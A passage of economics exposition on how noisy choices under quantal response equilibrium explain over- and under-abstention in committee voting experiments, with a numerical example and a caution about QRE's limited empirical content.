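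Noise can also produce too much abstention, because it moves every choice probability towards an even split. Voters who should always abstain will sometimes vote, and voters who should all vote against the larger group of partisans will sometimes abstain. One would expect such errors to produce the incomplete adjustment that Battaglini and colleagues found.

Slight noise in members' choices can cause frequent abstention when voting and abstaining give the group nearly the same chance of being right. In the committee with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, suppose one of the two less accurate members expects the other to vote half the time. The group is right 88.9% of the time if the member votes and 87.5% if the member abstains. Because the difference is only 1.4 percentage points, a member whose choices are slightly noisy will abstain nearly half the time. Errors of this kind, or a simple habit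 of leaving decisions to experts, could account for abstention like that in Morton and Tyran's experiment, where everyone should have voted.

A good fit to such data is weak evidence for QRE unless the researcher restricts the kinds of error in advance. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that without further assumptions QRE can match any pattern of choices in any game of this form. Softmax with the same β for every voter is easier to test, because a single value of β must then fit the abstention rates of both informed and uninformed voters, with and without partisans.
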